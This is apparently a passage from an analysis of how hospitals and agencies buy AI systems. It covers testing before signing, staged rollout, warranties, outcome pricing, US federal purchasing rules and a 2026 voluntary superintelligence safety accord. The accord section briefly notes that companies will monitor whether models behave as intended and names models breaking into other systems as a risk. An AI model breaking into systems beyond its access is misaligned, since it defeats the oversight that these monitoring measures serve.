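Insisting on the test before signing may mean giving up a discount. Suppose the salesperson offers a price of $400,000 instead of $500,000 for a December signature with no refund. If the hospital signs, it pays $400,000 whether or not the system works. If it tests first and pays $500,000 only if the system passes, a 15% chance of failure makes the average payment $425,000. The discount is the better deal unless the chance of failure is above 20%. The hospital can take the discount and still protect its patients by refusing to use the system until it passes. But managers who have already spent $400,000 may be reluctant to accept that it failed.

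After the test, the hospital introduces the system in stages, starting with a few clinics and adding others if it works well. This limits the damage while the system is new, but the hospital also learns more slowly how reliable it is. A system that misses 15% of five emergencies a week will miss about three a month across the whole hospital. In clinics that handle a tenth of the messages, it will miss about one every 13 weeks, so a first month with no missed emergencies is almost no evidence of safety. The early stages are worthwhile mainly if nurses also read every message, which would be too expensive across the whole hospital but is affordable in a few clinics. The contract should treat a new use, such as moving from bills to urgent messages, as a new first stage with its own test.

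The right to cancel is useful when a problem appears later, for example because the vendor has replaced the underlying model. It is most useful to a hospital that can still do the job without the system. If the nurses who used to sort messages have left, the hospital can't cancel right away, even if the contract allows it. Customers who keep the right to cancel also pay more, because they give up the discounts that vendors such as Anthropic offer for long commitments.

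A warranty holds the vendor to the salesperson's claims. If the account executive says that the system catches 98% of emergencies, the hospital can ask for that claim in the contract, along with the test that will decide whether it is true. In the earlier example of the €1.1 million loss, this warranty reduced the hospital's share from €620,000 to €120,000. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, many vendors treat the AI FactSheet as marketing. A public agency could make a vendor's answers binding by attaching them to the contract. Some vendors would then check their answers more carefully, though others would probably delete the few figures they now give.

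### Paying for results

The most ambitious purchasing term makes the vendor's fee depend on what the system achieves. Companies that sell AI agents for customer service have led in adopting it, because solved problems are easier to count in customer service than in most work. When Intercom launched its agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each enquiry that Fin resolved and nothing for the others.

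The bill then depends on what counts as resolved. Intercom counted an enquiry as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Suppose Fin is credited with resolving 600 of the hospital's billing questions. If 200 patients say they are satisfied and 400 leave without asking for more help, but 100 of those 400 have given up, the hospital pays $594 for 500 real answers. The extra cost is trivial, but the incentive is more troubling, because the vendor also earns more if patients find it harder to reach a person. Zendesk, a competitor, has an AI model read each conversation and judge whether the agent solved the problem. This should catch some of the patients who gave up, but Zendesk then supplies both the agent and the model that judges it.

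Outcome pricing works worst where errors are rare and serious. If the hospital receives 500,000 messages a year and pays $1 for each one the system sorts correctly, the vendor earns close to $500,000. If the system misses 39 of the year's 260 emergencies, or 15%, the vendor loses $39.

The hospital could add a penalty of $5,000 for each missed emergency, which would raise the cost of those 39 errors to $195,000. The vendor's easiest response would be to mark far more messages as urgent, so the hospital would also need to charge for false alarms. At $2 per false alarm, the vendor would lose the least money by marking a message as urgent whenever the chance of an emergency was above about one in 2,500. If this overwhelmed the nurses, the hospital could raise the charge for false alarms to make the vendor less cautious. But the $5,000 penalty applies only to missed emergencies that somebody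 finds, so it gives the vendor a financial reason to prefer that nobody looks for them.

For ordinary work such as answering billing questions, paying by outcome is a good deal for buyers. It also makes useful products easier to try, because the first month costs little if the agent fails. Where the vendor bases commission on usage, outcome pricing also affects salespeople's pay, since they earn no commission on an agent that resolves nothing. In high-stakes work such as hospital care, buyers should still test the agent before live use, because any refund goes to the hospital and not to the patient.

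### Federal purchasing rules in the United States

The US government has imposed some of these terms on its own agencies. The main rules are in two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The first covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real use and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency must test the system by submitting queries and checking the answers. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers, and small pilots are exempt.

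The second memorandum, on contracts, directs agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, keep the ability to monitor performance, and stop vendors from training public models on the government's non-public data without consent. A third, from December 2025, added terms requiring large language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

None of these rules covers how vendors pay their salespeople, but the first weakens the effect of that pay, because an agency can no longer start using a product as soon as it signs the contract. The first rule also applies regardless of price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, an offer that few budget officials would scrutinise. An agency would still have to test one of those chatbots before using it to decide benefit claims.

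The rules apply only to the federal government. A veterans' hospital would have to test a system that sorts urgent messages, but a private hospital or a school district would not. A salesperson with a quota to meet may well approach the private hospital first, because it does not have to test the system.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on the safety of their most advanced models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text has four layers. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have independent directors oversee the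 results. The risks named in the text include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

None of the four layers concerns sales claims, sales pay or customers' contracts. A model could satisfy all of them and still misread messages in Spanish. The accord also leaves out many companies that sell AI to hospitals and schools, including Microsoft, Epic and Evolv.

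The six companies agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. They could include a rule that sales staff may not propose a high-stakes use until someone has tested it, but nothing obliges them to. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates, so the task force includes someone who knows about false sales claims.

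The audits could even make selling easier by giving buyers false confidence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, and warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the warning is sound. Buyers of eClinicalWorks's software trusted a certificate based on 16 drug codes. A hospital that hears "independently audited" in a sales meeting should ask whether the auditor measured anything like the hospital's own work.

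### Comparing the measures

The measures differ in which premise of the argument they address, and in whether anyone outside the vendor can tell that it has complied.

| Measure | What it addresses | Who can check compliance | Cost to useful adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on accelerators and quotas | Sellers' conduct (premise 1) | A regulator with access to pay plans | Less selling effort, so some buyers never hear of good systems |
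| Commission held back until a test | Sellers' conduct (premise 1) | The vendor, unless a contract allows an audit | Sellers may avoid customers who test slowly |
| Testing before live use | Buyers' knowledge and early use (premises 2 and 3) | The buyer | Weeks of delay and staff time |
| Staged rollout | Early use (premise 3) | The buyer | Slower savings |
| Warranties and cancellation rights | Who bears the cost (premise 4) | The buyer and the courts | Higher prices |
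| Outcome pricing | Buyers' knowledge and who bears the cost (premises 2 and 4) | Both sides, if they agree on what counts | Low for routine work, high where success is hard to measure |

Rules on pay are the hardest to check from outside. A vendor could tell a hospital that it holds back commission until the test, but still pay the salesperson a "market development bonus" when the contract is signed. A very large customer might get the right to inspect the pay plan, but a hospital spending $500,000 a year probably wouldn't. It can still ask the account executive how the commission works and whether it will change on 1 January, and even a refusal to answer would be informative.

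Testing before live use is easier to check, because the hospital either has the results or doesn't. It also protects patients from over-eager executives at both the hospital and the vendor. But the buyers who most need testing, such as small cities, are the least able to do it, and they have too little bargaining power to change a standard contract. If the law required every buyer to test, some small buyers would go without products that would have helped them.

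Shared purchasing would reduce the work each hospital has to do to negotiate terms and test a product. American hospitals already buy many of their supplies through purchasing groups, which could negotiate once, on behalf of hundreds of members, for a warranty, a pass mark and a right to cancel. A group could also write the test and let each hospital run it on its own messages, which would take a small hospital days instead of weeks. The salesperson would then have to persuade one large customer that has its own experts and whose only reason to hurry before 31 December would be a discount.
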